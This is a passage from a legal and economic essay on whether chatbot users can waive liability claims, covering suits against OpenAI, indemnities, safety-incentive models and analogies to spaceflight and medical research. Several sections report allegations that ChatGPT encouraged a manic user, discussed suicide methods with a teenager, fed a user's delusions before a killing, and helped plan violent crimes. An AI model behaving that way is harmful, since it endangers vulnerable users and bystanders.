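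Even if the contract stands, the traditional defence is hard to use against someone who is too ill to appreciate the danger. A man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). If a jury believes him, OpenAI would be arguing that he understood a risk that ChatGPT was making harder for him to recognise.

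When a user has died, the company has another argument that needs no contract. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own deliberate act, which broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. The rule resembles assumption of risk in treating the death as a choice. Courts have made exceptions where

- the defendant's wrong caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse or understand the act,
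- the defendant had custody or care of the person, as a hospital or jail does, or
- in some states, suicide was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did.

California's closest precedent for a chatbot may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, killed himself after receiving counselling from his church's pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to do so. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is even less of a therapist than a pastor is. The families can answer that they allege more than a failure to refer, because they also claim that ChatGPT discouraged users from seeking help and, in Adam Raine's case, discussed suicide methods.

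OpenAI also points to Adam's earlier problems. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, notes that the parties will have to litigate causation case by case, because many things contribute to a suicide. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. At roughly one user in 670, such conversations are plainly foreseeable. But nearly all of those users survive the week, so a family needs evidence of what ChatGPT wrote to the person who died, beyond the fact that he talked to it.

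### Families of users who died

After a death, the estate can bring a survival claim to pursue the dead person's own right to compensation, and relatives can bring a wrongful-death claim for their own losses. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines sue both individually and as their son's successors.

A valid waiver defeats the survival claim, since the estate has no better rights than the dead person had. States disagree about whether it also defeats the relatives' claim. A New Jersey appeal court held in 2004 that a diver's release did not stop his heirs from suing, because they had not agreed to it. California courts also describe the claim as belonging to the relatives, but in 1988 an appeal court there rejected a claim by the parents of a young man who had drowned on a scuba course. It reasoned that the organisers could not be liable to the family for negligence that he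 had excused.

New Jersey's position fits better with Sugarman's distinction between accepting a danger and agreeing to bear its cost. A diver who signs a waiver gives up his own right to damages, but careless instruction is still careless after he signs. The argument for California's rule is practical. A waiver would be worth little to a diving school if it did not protect the school after fatal accidents, when damages are usually highest.

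In California, a family that has never seen a chatbot's terms can lose its case because of them. The family can still rely on the usual limits on waivers, such as the exception for gross negligence.

### Bystanders

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco that December. According to Fortune (2025), the bank alleges that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's delusions until he saw his mother as an enemy, and that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. When Soelberg suggested that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT allegedly described this as part of an assassination plot.

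Soelberg's estate filed a separate suit in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it while the state case continued, partly because one case centres on her killing and the other on his suicide, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported.

The two suits make a clear comparison because they concern the same conversations. Soelberg was the user, so OpenAI can cite its terms against his estate and argue that his death was his own act. Adams agreed to nothing, so her claim would be just as strong even if a judge enforced every clause in OpenAI's terms against her son. Similarly, McGee's use of Autopilot did not bar the victims' claims in Key Largo. Her executor is at a different disadvantage because a bystander does not have the user's chat history. The bank says that OpenAI has refused to hand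 all of it over.

OpenAI's defences to bystanders' claims therefore concern its own conduct. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn in a way that would have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has also had to answer a free-speech defence. Reese Gourley, whom the gunman injured, sued in August 2026 (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

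The defence about duty has a solid basis, because American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crimes. The best-known exception is California's *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, which requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI is not a therapist, and hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. A rule requiring it to report every disturbing conversation would expose many harmless users to the police, including people writing crime novels.

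But a plaintiff who says that ChatGPT helped plan a crime is complaining about what the product did, and companies must ordinarily take reasonable care with their products even without a special relationship. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband. OpenAI could hardly call a murder unforeseeable if its product had written the plan. Courts still have to decide whether a company "knows" the contents of a conversation that no employee has read. The answer should depend partly on whether the company's monitoring flagged the conversation.

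Knowledge is easier to prove once somebody complains, because the company can no longer say that it knew nothing. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first heard of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. A San Francisco judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

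A user's conduct can reduce what a bystander receives, even though his consent cannot. In many states a company pays only its own percentage of the blame, and if the user has no money the victim bears the rest. Tesla's 33 percent share is an example. The rule can differ for deliberate crimes. Florida's high court held in 1997 that a careless business could not reduce its share by blaming the gunman who shot its customer. The legislature changed that in 2023 for claims against property owners, but the change may not cover AI companies, whose customers are not on their premises. If the older rule applies, a jury that found OpenAI careless in the Florida State cases could not assign most of the damages to the gunman.

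### Patients, clients, job applicants and workers

AI can also harm people when someone else chooses to use it on their behalf or about them. A doctor who relies on a wrong dose from a chatbot has accepted the chatbot's terms, but the patient has not. The patient can sue the doctor for malpractice, and the doctor cannot use the chatbot's disclaimer as an excuse. The disclaimer may even count against her, since it included a warning to check the chatbot's answers.

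The patient's claim against the developer is less secure. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. If courts extended the rule to medical AI, a clear warning to the doctor could defeat the patient's failure-to-warn claim, but it would not defeat a claim that the system's design was defective.

Clients of lawyers and financial advisers usually lose only money, so they will mostly have to sue the professional. Job applicants can rely on discrimination law. Workday's software had screened Derek Mobley's applications to many employers, and in 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. Workday's contracts with those employers could not waive his rights, and the US Supreme Court has held since 1974 that workers cannot sign away in advance their own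 protection against employment discrimination.

Workers' compensation usually bars an employee injured by an AI-controlled machine from suing her employer. She can still sue the machine's maker, whatever her employer agreed to when buying the machine. The maker may argue that she knew of the danger, but she may have had no more choice about facing it than Lamson did.

### Sending the bill to the user

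Since companies cannot bind outsiders, several of them require every user to indemnify them instead.

Suppose a man uses a companion chatbot whose terms contain such a clause, and in a delusional state he attacks a neighbour. A jury orders the company to pay the neighbour $3 million. The company owes her the full amount, because she is not a party to the indemnity and it is no defence to her claim. The company can then try to recover the money from the man. If he has $40,000 in savings, it will get roughly that at most, and may get less if he goes bankrupt. His home insurance probably won't pay, because such policies normally exclude injuries that the policyholder meant to cause. Similarly, an indemnity from McGee for Tesla's share of the Key Largo damages would have been worth only what he owned.

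The company may not recover even that much. California courts interpret indemnities strictly, and usually refuse to make someone pay for a company's own active negligence unless the wording clearly requires it. A judge could also find it unconscionable to make a consumer insure a large company against its own mistakes. Parents can also cite a 2004 case in which a federal court in West Virginia refused to let a rafting company use a parent's indemnity to cover a child's claim that it had violated a safety law. Enforcing the indemnity would have made the family pay the child's compensation.

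An indemnity can still frighten ordinary people. Joan Tongol invited her son's friends to a birthday party at a New Jersey trampoline park. After one family sued, the park's operator brought her into the case as a defendant (Messano (2021)). The appeal court held that she had no authority to commit another family's child to arbitration. A parent who lets other children use her chatbot account could face a similar claim, even if a judge later rejects it.

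Indemnities matter much more when the user is a business. A hospital that uses a developer's model in its own patient service can negotiate the indemnity, insure against it and pay what it owes. An injured patient may have two solvent companies to sue, and the indemnity determines which of them bears the loss.

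## How do waivers change what deployers spend on safety?

A waiver affects whether a deployer or its users have more reason to prevent harm, much as an indemnity between a hospital and a developer affects which of them has more reason to prevent a patient's injury. Economists disagree about how much this matters, because a company that pays for accidents passes the cost on in its prices, and customers who bear their own losses have a reason to look for safer products.

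### A fix that costs $60 per user

Suppose a deployer offers a home-repair chatbot, and every year 2 percent of its users follow a wrong answer and lose $10,000 each. These are round numbers for illustration, and a real chatbot would probably be less dangerous. The expected harm is $200 per user. The deployer could halve the accident rate by retraining and testing the chatbot for $60 per user. That would avert $100 of harm per user, a net gain of $40.

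If the deployer has to compensate everyone who is hurt, it makes the fix, because $60 for the fix plus $100 in compensation is less than the $200 in compensation it would otherwise pay. If users have waived their claims, the deployer pays no compensation, but it still needs customers. Users who know the risk and can see the fix will pay up to $100 extra for the safer chatbot, so a deployer that makes the fix and charges $60 extra wins their business. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, conclude that no liability is the better rule under these conditions, because companies take care anyway and nobody pays lawyers.

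In 1977 the economist Michael Spence analysed a less favourable case, in which buyers misjudge the danger. If users perceive only a quarter of the true risk, they think the fix will save them $25, and they won't pay $60 for it. So the deployer doesn't make the fix, and each user is $40 worse off on average. Liability would solve this problem even if users kept misjudging the risk, because the deployer would pay for every accident.

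Liability also affects how much people use a risky product. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that including the cost of accidents in a product's price discourages people who underestimate the danger from buying too much. A free chatbot has no price to raise, so its deployer would have to respond to liability in some other way, such as having the chatbot refuse the riskiest questions.

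The best form of liability may depend on competition. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) finds that when sellers face little competition, strict liability still leads to the right level of safety, but they sell too little. If their market power is large enough, a negligence rule works better. Users then bear the harm that remains after the company has taken proper care, and because they underestimate this harm, they buy more, which offsets the sales lost to high prices. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability for them, but it does not support waivers of negligence.

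### Why informed users might waive anyway

Now suppose users know the risk exactly but cannot tell whether the deployer has made the fix. Suppose also that each accident leads to a claim that costs $3,000 to handle, and that competition keeps prices equal to costs.

| What users choose | Fix | Accidents | Handling claims | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the right to sue | $60 | $100 | $30 | $190 |
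| One user waives and the rest do not | $60 | $100 | $0 | $160 for that user |
| Everyone waives | $0 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| One user keeps the right and the rest waive | $0 | $200 | $60 | $260 for that user |

Each user saves money by waiving, whatever the others do. Once everyone has waived, the deployer has no reason to pay for a fix that its customers can't see, and each user pays $200 instead of $190.

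Arlen (2010) makes this argument about medical malpractice in *Contracting over liability*. The safety that lawsuits produce is a collective good because it also protects patients who have given up the right to sue. She notes that most opponents of malpractice waivers had conceded that the option to waive could not hurt informed, rational patients. In the example, having that option leaves each of them $10 worse off.

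Fixes to AI models fit this pattern well. When a company retrains a model, the change normally reaches every user, including those who have waived their claims. One user's decision to keep the right to sue has almost no effect on whether the company retrains, and users can't easily check whether it did. The argument is weaker for safeguards that a company can sell separately. For example, a deployer could offer human review of every answer to customers who pay for it, and those customers would notice if the review didn't happen.

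The problem is worse when companies must invest in safety before customers decide whether to sign a waiver. Wickelgren (2006), in *The Inefficiency of Contractually-Based Liability with Rational Consumers*, shows that once a company has paid for safety, its customers can save the legal costs by waiving in return for a lower price. The company foresees this and does not invest. Arlen and MacLeod (2003) add that a doctor's skill lasts for years, so a patient who signs a one-year contract gives up little by waiving, although a decade of such waivers would leave doctors less skilled. Similarly, many AI subscriptions run for a month, and the company has already trained the model the subscriber will use.

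Differences between users can also lead the deployer to skip the fix. Suppose half the users are careful and half are careless, and the fix cuts the accident rate from 1.2 to 0.2 percent for careful users and from 2.8 to 1.8 percent for careless ones. The deployer cannot tell them apart, so with full compensation it charges everyone $190. A careful user would do better with a waiver and no fix, since her expected harm would be only $120. She knows the fix would be worth $100 to her, but she gives it up to avoid paying for other people's accidents. When the careful users leave, the price for the rest rises to $294, so they too would do better to waive and bear their own expected harm of $280.

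This is a simplified version of the argument in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability* (Choi and Spier, 2010). The paper opens with Joseph Mullan, a certified pilot who built an aircraft from a kit and crashed it on a Colorado runway in 1980. Mullan had helped draft the sales contract, including its waiver, and a federal appeals court did not consider the waiver unconscionable. Choi and Spier argue that such a buyer's understanding does not settle the matter, because informed buyers can still make the products everyone buys less safe. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) finds that a company will disclaim liability and spend too little on safety when the customers who have the most accidents also gain the most from the product, even after subtracting the harm. Heavy users of a chatbot may well fit that description.

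### What users do for themselves

Accidents also depend on what users do, and full compensation can make users careless. Suppose a user of the repaired chatbot could check its answer against the heater's manual. The check costs her $5 in time and averts $20 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the deployer pays for every accident whether or not she checked, she gains nothing by checking and skips it.

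Comparative fault gives the user a reason to check, because with $100 of expected harm, any cut in her award above 5 percent costs her more than the $5 check. The deployer still pays most of the cost of accidents, so it also has a reason to make the fix.

A waiver would also give the user a reason to check, since she would bear the loss herself, but only if she understood the risk. If she perceived only a quarter of it, she would think the check saved her $5, exactly what it costs. Comparative fault also depends on her perception. If she underestimated the risk by the same amount, she would check only if she expected to lose more than 20 percent of her award for not checking. Most people also try to avoid burns because of the pain, whatever a court might award later.

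### The case for letting people choose

The example assumed that handling claims costs only $30 per user. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar an injured consumer receives, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. If they spent exactly one dollar, handling claims would cost $100 per user, and the total with liability would be $260. Users would be $60 better off with no lawsuits and no fix. In the example, liability is worth having only if handling each claim costs less than $4,000.

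Negligence claims may be much cheaper overall. A deployer that has made the fix can defend itself by proving it took care, so most people injured afterwards would have little reason to sue. If courts always recognised careful companies, deployers would make the fix to avoid liability, and the total cost would be close to $160. But courts make mistakes, and an injured user may have to sue to learn whether the company was careful.

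The right to sue may also produce less safety than the example suggests. Leaving legal costs aside, the deployer saves $100 by making the fix only if every injured user collects. If half of them do, the fix saves $50, so the deployer won't spend $60 on it. Arlen and MacLeod point out that if a careless doctor has a one-in-eight chance of paying, damages would need to be eight times the harm to give the right incentive. Courts seldom award damages close to that multiple.

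Some scholars would let people choose because of these costs. Richard Epstein argued for this in medicine in the 1970s, and Epstein (1986) described malpractice law as judicial regulation that patients and doctors generally can't change by contract. Alan Schwartz proposed in 1988 that sellers quote two prices, one with strict liability and one without, which would make the $50 option in Jones's skydiving contract a general practice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) proposed letting patients waive malpractice claims in return for cheaper care.

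Bet On It's *Liability, Disclaimers, and Adverse Selection* gives a numerical version of the argument about a car park. Liability costs the owner $100 per customer but is worth only $10 to each customer. If the owner disclaims it and cuts the price by $30, each customer gains $20 and the owner gains $70 per customer. Customers would still gain even if the waiver revealed that the car park had twice the usual risk, because liability would then be worth $20 to each of them, less than the $30 price cut.

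A discount compensates customers for waiving their right to sue only if the danger stays the same afterward. In the chatbot example, that right was valuable mainly because it kept the accident rate at 1 percent, and a discount equal to expected damages at that rate would not compensate users for a rate of 2 percent. In their response to Thaler and Sunstein, Baker and Lytton welcome the use of behavioural economics in malpractice reform but reject the waiver proposal, and urge policymakers to consider the facts carefully first. With Schwartz's two prices, customers who chose the lower one would depend on their own insurers to press companies to be careful. Daughety and Reinganum doubt that this would work well, because insurers have the same reasons as companies to resist large claims.

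### Can reputation and regulation replace lawsuits?

Polinsky and Shavell argue that the benefits of product liability are easy to overstate, because companies have other reasons to be careful. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent after contaminated capsules killed seven people in 1982. Odwalla, a juice company, lost 90 percent of its sales after an E. coli outbreak in 1996. Regulators also push companies to be careful, and most injured people have some insurance. They conclude that the case for liability is weak for widely sold products, where reporters and regulators are most alert to danger, but they do not call for immediate changes in the law.

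Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same journal that the evidence could not support this conclusion, and that product liability law also lets injured people hold a company to account. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave out this kind of accountability, following the convention in economics of not weighing fairness. Daughety and Reinganum cite another of Goldberg and Zipursky's objections, that customers can be hard to tell from outsiders, as when a smoker's family breathes the smoke.

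Polinsky and Shavell's argument gives OpenAI's waiver only weak support, even though ChatGPT is very widely sold. They accept that reputation works poorly when harms are rare or hard to trace to the product, as is true of most harms from a chatbot's wrong answers. Their other condition is strong regulation. One of their examples is drugs, which go through clinical trials before sale and which the Food and Drug Administration then polices with a drug centre of about 3,000 staff. General-purpose chatbots have faced no comparable regulation before release.

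Waivers can also weaken the reputational pressure that is supposed to replace lawsuits. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that lawsuits produce information about how to avoid accidents, which markets would undersupply because everyone can use it. Polinsky and Shavell agree that litigation can alert the public and regulators to a danger. For example, the public learned from the Raines' complaint how many of Adam's messages OpenAI's monitoring had allegedly flagged. A waiver that kept the family from suing would have removed that pressure on OpenAI.

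Health insurance also weakens the market's response. Polinsky and Shavell note that about half the money in American injury awards is for pain and other losses that ordinary insurance doesn't cover. If a user's insurers would pay for the other half of a $10,000 accident, the fix saves her only $50 of her own money. She won't pay $60 for it even if she fully understands the risk, and her insurers and their other customers bear part of the harm.

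Users' waivers can also harm outsiders. If each heater fire also caused $2,000 of damage next door, the neighbour could still sue, but the fix would save the deployer only $20 on neighbours' claims. If users waived their claims, the deployer would drop the fix and the neighbour would have twice as many fires. If each fire caused $7,000 of damage next door, the fix would save $70 and the deployer would make the fix even if every user had waived. Liability to outsiders can therefore protect users too, but only when outsiders suffer enough of the harm.

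High liability costs can also keep useful products off the market. Suppose a user would pay up to $230 for the chatbot, on top of what it costs to run. She buys it at a total cost of $190 but not at $260. Even the less safe version with a waiver, at $200, would have been worth having. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones, and that a bias against new kinds of risk would discourage innovations that might be safer overall. This is a serious concern for medical chatbots, although juries can weigh a chatbot's benefits against its errors when deciding whether the company was careful.

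### What happened to aircraft, cars and patients

Some of the best evidence on removing liability comes from small aircraft. By the early 1990s, American manufacturers were defending suits over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which exempted them from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) uses that cutoff to estimate what happens when owners and pilots can no longer sue the manufacturer. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). This seems to be mainly because owners flew a little less and avoided riskier flights, and they also took more precautions.

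In the chatbot example, a fall of that size would cut the harm under universal waivers from $200 to about $173. That figure plus the cost of the extra care compares well with $190 under liability, so the finding is worth taking seriously. The finding also suggests that comparative fault does not fully restore care, because most states already had it when these owners changed their behaviour.

But the study can't show how waivers affect a company's safety spending, because the manufacturers had sold the planes long before and no longer controlled them. That is also why it isolates the behaviour of owners so well. A company that runs a chatbot can still change it, and a waiver gives the company less reason to improve it. The closest AI comparison to an 18-year-old plane is a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. Pilots are also trained, inspect their planes and can choose not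 to fly in bad weather. A chatbot user can use the chatbot less or check more answers, but she is less able to tell which answers are dangerous.

Liability can reduce safety by making new products expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability expenses for small aircraft rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, which they say cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying older planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by an estimated 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Liability's effect would be smaller if recession caused part of the fall in sales. Hosted chatbots don't age in this way, because the company can replace the old version for everyone at once, but liability could still reduce safety if it led careful companies to refuse medical questions and people turned to unsupervised models instead.

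Polinsky and Shavell review several older studies that found no safety benefit from the growth of liability. Small-aircraft manufacturers' spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but fatal accident rates fell more slowly than before. A statistical study of American motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 found that the growth of liability had essentially no effect. The average number of suits over the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine did not change.

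Regulators oversaw all three industries closely, and many other things affected accident rates in those years. The vehicle research also included five case studies, one of them on the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. These found that liability was never necessary for a safety improvement but may sometimes have been enough to cause one or speed it up. The vaccine evidence shows little about AI systems, because the vaccine stayed the same, while developers can change an AI system quickly.

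Arlen and MacLeod also argue that studies of short-term effects may miss some of the harm from removing liability. If safety depends on investments that last for years, the damage may be small at first and grow later. Evidence from American hospitals fits this prediction. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), compared five states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, and found that patient safety declined gradually after the caps.

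*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) seems to show the opposite. It studied military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers could not sue for negligent treatment but family members treated there could. The hospitals spent about 5 percent less on inpatients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. The two results may be compatible. The soldiers shared doctors, training and equipment with patients who could sue, so they resemble the one user who waives while everyone else keeps the right. The caps applied to everyone in the state, so they resemble the row in which everyone waives. The match is imperfect because a cap only reduces damages, but like a cap, an AI company's standard terms apply to nearly all its users at once.

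The evidence from ski slopes and gyms is less useful here, because it concerns lawsuits won and businesses that stayed open, not injuries.

### Deployers that cannot pay

Liability gives a company with few assets little incentive to spend on safety. The fix would cost a deployer with 1,000 users $60,000. If everything the deployer owns is worth $50,000, a court can't take more than that, so the deployer has no financial reason to make the fix, whether or not its users sign waivers.

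Arlen and MacLeod considered the same problem with doctors, many of whom could not pay the full cost of a fatal mistake. They proposed making managed care organisations, the American health insurers that contract with networks of doctors, liable for those doctors' negligence as well. This would apply even to organisations that don't control how the doctors work, because otherwise an insurer could escape liability by supervising less. Similarly, if an AI developer were liable for small deployers' mistakes only when it monitored them, it would have a reason not to monitor them. The comparison is imperfect, because a health insurer has detailed records of how each doctor's patients fare, while a developer may know little about what happens to a deployer's customers.

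Insurance is another way to ensure that victims are paid, and its effect on safety depends on how insurers set premiums. If an insurer charges the deployer $200 per user without the fix and $100 with it, the deployer will spend $60 on the fix to save $100. If the insurer charges every deployer $150, the fix saves nothing. Cato Institute's *Reforming Medical Malpractice Insurance* describes malpractice cover as close to the second case, because premiums hardly reflect a doctor's own claims record. An insurer that tests chatbots before covering them could tie premiums more closely to safety, since it can check for a fix that users can't see.

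Some insurers have preferred not to cover harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from a business's general liability policy. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A large deployer that loses its cover has to pay for accidents itself, so it has more reason to prevent them. A small one may be unable to pay. Both have more reason to rely on waivers.

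Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies for losses caused by faulty chatbots. Armilla assesses the chatbot first, and the policy pays if the chatbot later performs worse than expected. This rewards a deployer for keeping its chatbot from getting worse, but not for improving it. If the home-repair chatbot had a 2 percent accident rate when Armilla assessed it and still had that rate a year later, the policy would pay nothing for the fires.

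## How has the law let people accept the risks of experimental activities?

A deployer that cannot insure its chatbot has one more reason to want users to bear the risk. American law allows a similar arrangement for space tourists and for some patients who take unapproved drugs, but forbids it in medical research. In 2025 a US senator proposed a related arrangement for AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use.

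### Passengers on private rockets

Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, a company may fly a paying passenger only after describing the risks and the vehicle's safety record in writing. It must also disclose that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and the passenger must consent in writing.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, fills in the details in a regulation known as 14 CFR 460.45. According to the FAA's *Guidance on Informing Crew and Space Flight Participants of Risk* (2017), the company must disclose in plain language

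- each known hazard that could cause death, serious injury or lasting disability,
- that there are also hazards nobody knows about,
- how many people have flown to space and how many of them died or were seriously injured, and
- how often its own vehicle has flown and had accidents.

Passengers must get a chance to ask questions aloud, and the consent they sign must name the specific vehicle. The company must give them the written disclosure before it takes payment, though it may accept a refundable deposit earlier. Customers at the Connecticut snowtubing hill, by contrast, first saw the waiver when they arrived.

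The company's disclosures can still lack detail because it is allowed to describe hazards at a "general system level", so it can report a fuel pump fault as a hazard in the propulsion system. Mondaq's *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind* argues that companies describe identical risks so differently that their passengers get very different ideas of the danger.

Passengers can't learn much from even a complete safety record, because so few flights have taken place. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counted 51 licensed or permitted American missions by May 2025. One of the 36 suborbital flights, a 2014 test, ended in a crash that killed a crew member. None of the 15 orbital flights ended in disaster, but a company would still have about an even chance of completing 15 flights safely if the true risk were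 one in 22 per flight. A chatbot company can test its product on thousands of questions in an afternoon, so it has much less excuse for being vague about the risks.

### What passengers give up

Consenting under federal law did not originally stop a passenger from suing the space flight company, so states that wanted launch business passed their own immunity laws. Virginia was first, in 2007, and Florida soon followed, according to Pluribus News. The Code of Virginia's *Civil immunity for space flight entities* (2023) protects the company only if the passenger has given informed consent, and it also binds the passenger's heirs.

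State spaceflight laws differ on liability for carelessness. Under the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code's *Limited Liability*, a passenger who has signed the required forms can sue over an injury only if the company caused it intentionally or through gross negligence showing wilful or wanton disregard for safety. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to spaceflight entity liability* (2023) is closer to the ski and horse-riding statutes because it protects companies only from claims about inherent risks. A company also loses this immunity if it does not have passengers sign a warning that ends, "You are assuming the risk of participating in this spaceflight activity."

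In 2015 Congress went further and required the company and its passengers to waive claims against each other as a condition of a launch licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reciprocal waiver of claims requirements*, the waivers apply "regardless of fault", except for wilful misconduct. The requirement was due to lapse in September 2025, but an amendment recorded in the U.S. Code extended it to 30 September 2028. In May 2025 the Texas Legislature passed a bill making these waivers enforceable in the state.

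Suppose a technician skips an inspection, a valve fails and a passenger is burned. Florida's statute probably would not bar her claim, since a skipped inspection is not a risk inherent in spaceflight. Texas's statute would bar it unless the lapse was gross negligence of the required kind. As worded, the federal waiver would bar it in both states, even for gross negligence. No space tourist has died on a commercial mission, so courts have had few chances to decide whether the waiver overrides a state rule that is more generous to passengers.

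People on the ground are far better protected. Under the U.S. Code's *Acquiring United States Government property and services*, a launch company must carry insurance for the largest loss it is likely to cause them, or show that it can pay for that loss itself. The law caps this requirement at $500 million per launch, or less if insurers do not offer that much coverage at a reasonable price.

### Who checks the rocket

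The FAA's job is to protect the public below the rocket, but Congress has barred it from issuing general safety rules for the people on board until 1 January 2028. This restriction, known as the learning period, was originally due to end in 2012, and Congress has extended it several times, most recently in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) still gave the 2028 date in mid-November.

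The FAA does check that passengers have given informed consent, according to its *Human Space Flight*, and no passenger may fly until the vehicle has performed as intended on a test flight. The agency can also restrict a design or practice that has seriously injured someone on board or come close to doing so, although it issued no new rules after the 2014 crash.

In 2023 the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. An independent review by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, recommended letting the learning period expire and found no sign that it had helped the industry develop its own standards. But an industry committee reported in April 2025 that it saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework", and a SpaceX executive had warned that early rules could freeze the technology. That concern was reasonable in 2004 but is weaker now because,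 according to RAND, the industry still had significant work to do on its standards after two decades.

Space passengers therefore give up most of their right to sue, while regulators are largely unable to protect them. The main remaining incentive for companies to keep passengers safe is their reputation. This incentive is probably stronger for rocket companies than for chatbot companies, because explosions are widely reported.

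### Patients who take unapproved drugs

The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets some patients take a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, without the agency's permission. The patient must have a life-threatening condition, and a doctor must certify that the patient has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial, a small early study that mainly tests safety, and still be in development.

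The patient must give written informed consent, but the Act does not specify what the patient has to be told. It also exempts these treatments from the FDA regulations that list what a consent form must contain and require an ethics board's review.

Under the Act, a patient cannot sue the doctor or pharmacist except for reckless or wilful misconduct, gross negligence or an intentional wrong. That exception appears in the clause on doctors and pharmacists, so the natural reading is that manufacturers are immune even from those claims. The Act also bars anyone from suing a company for refusing to supply a drug.

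Few patients have used the law, and the FDA's annual summaries list only a handful of drugs a year. One reason is that an older route, expanded access, already worked fairly well. The FDA allowed 99 percent of the nearly 5,800 expanded access requests it received in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The more common obstacle was the manufacturer, which may have little of the drug to spare and may worry about distracting from its trials. Immunity did not remove those obstacles, and the Act also limits what a company can charge. Fear of lawsuits is therefore not necessarily what keeps an experimental product from the people who want it. AI companies have released their products to hundreds of millions of people without any such immunity.

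### Volunteers in medical research

Federal research rules take the opposite approach. Under 45 CFR 46.116, a consent form may not make research subjects waive any of their legal rights, or release the researchers, their institution or the sponsor from liability for negligence. The ban also covers wording that only appears to do so, so a phrase like "at your sole risk" would probably violate it. The rule applies to research that the federal government conducts or funds, and the FDA has a matching rule for trials of the products it regulates.

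The consent form must describe the foreseeable risks and the alternatives. If the study involves more than minimal risk, the form must also explain whether injured subjects will get treatment or compensation. Before anyone enrols, a review board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. The board must have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution.

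The rules for research on people are strict largely because of a syphilis study in Tuskegee, Alabama. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis without telling them what they had, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. Public outrage led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974, which led to the modern rules.

There is also a reason of principle to treat research subjects differently from space tourists. A space tourist buys an experience for herself, whereas a research subject takes a risk largely so that other people can learn something. The person asking for consent may be the subject's own doctor, who also wants the study to succeed. A waiver would make the subject bear the harm caused by the carelessness of people who benefit from her help.

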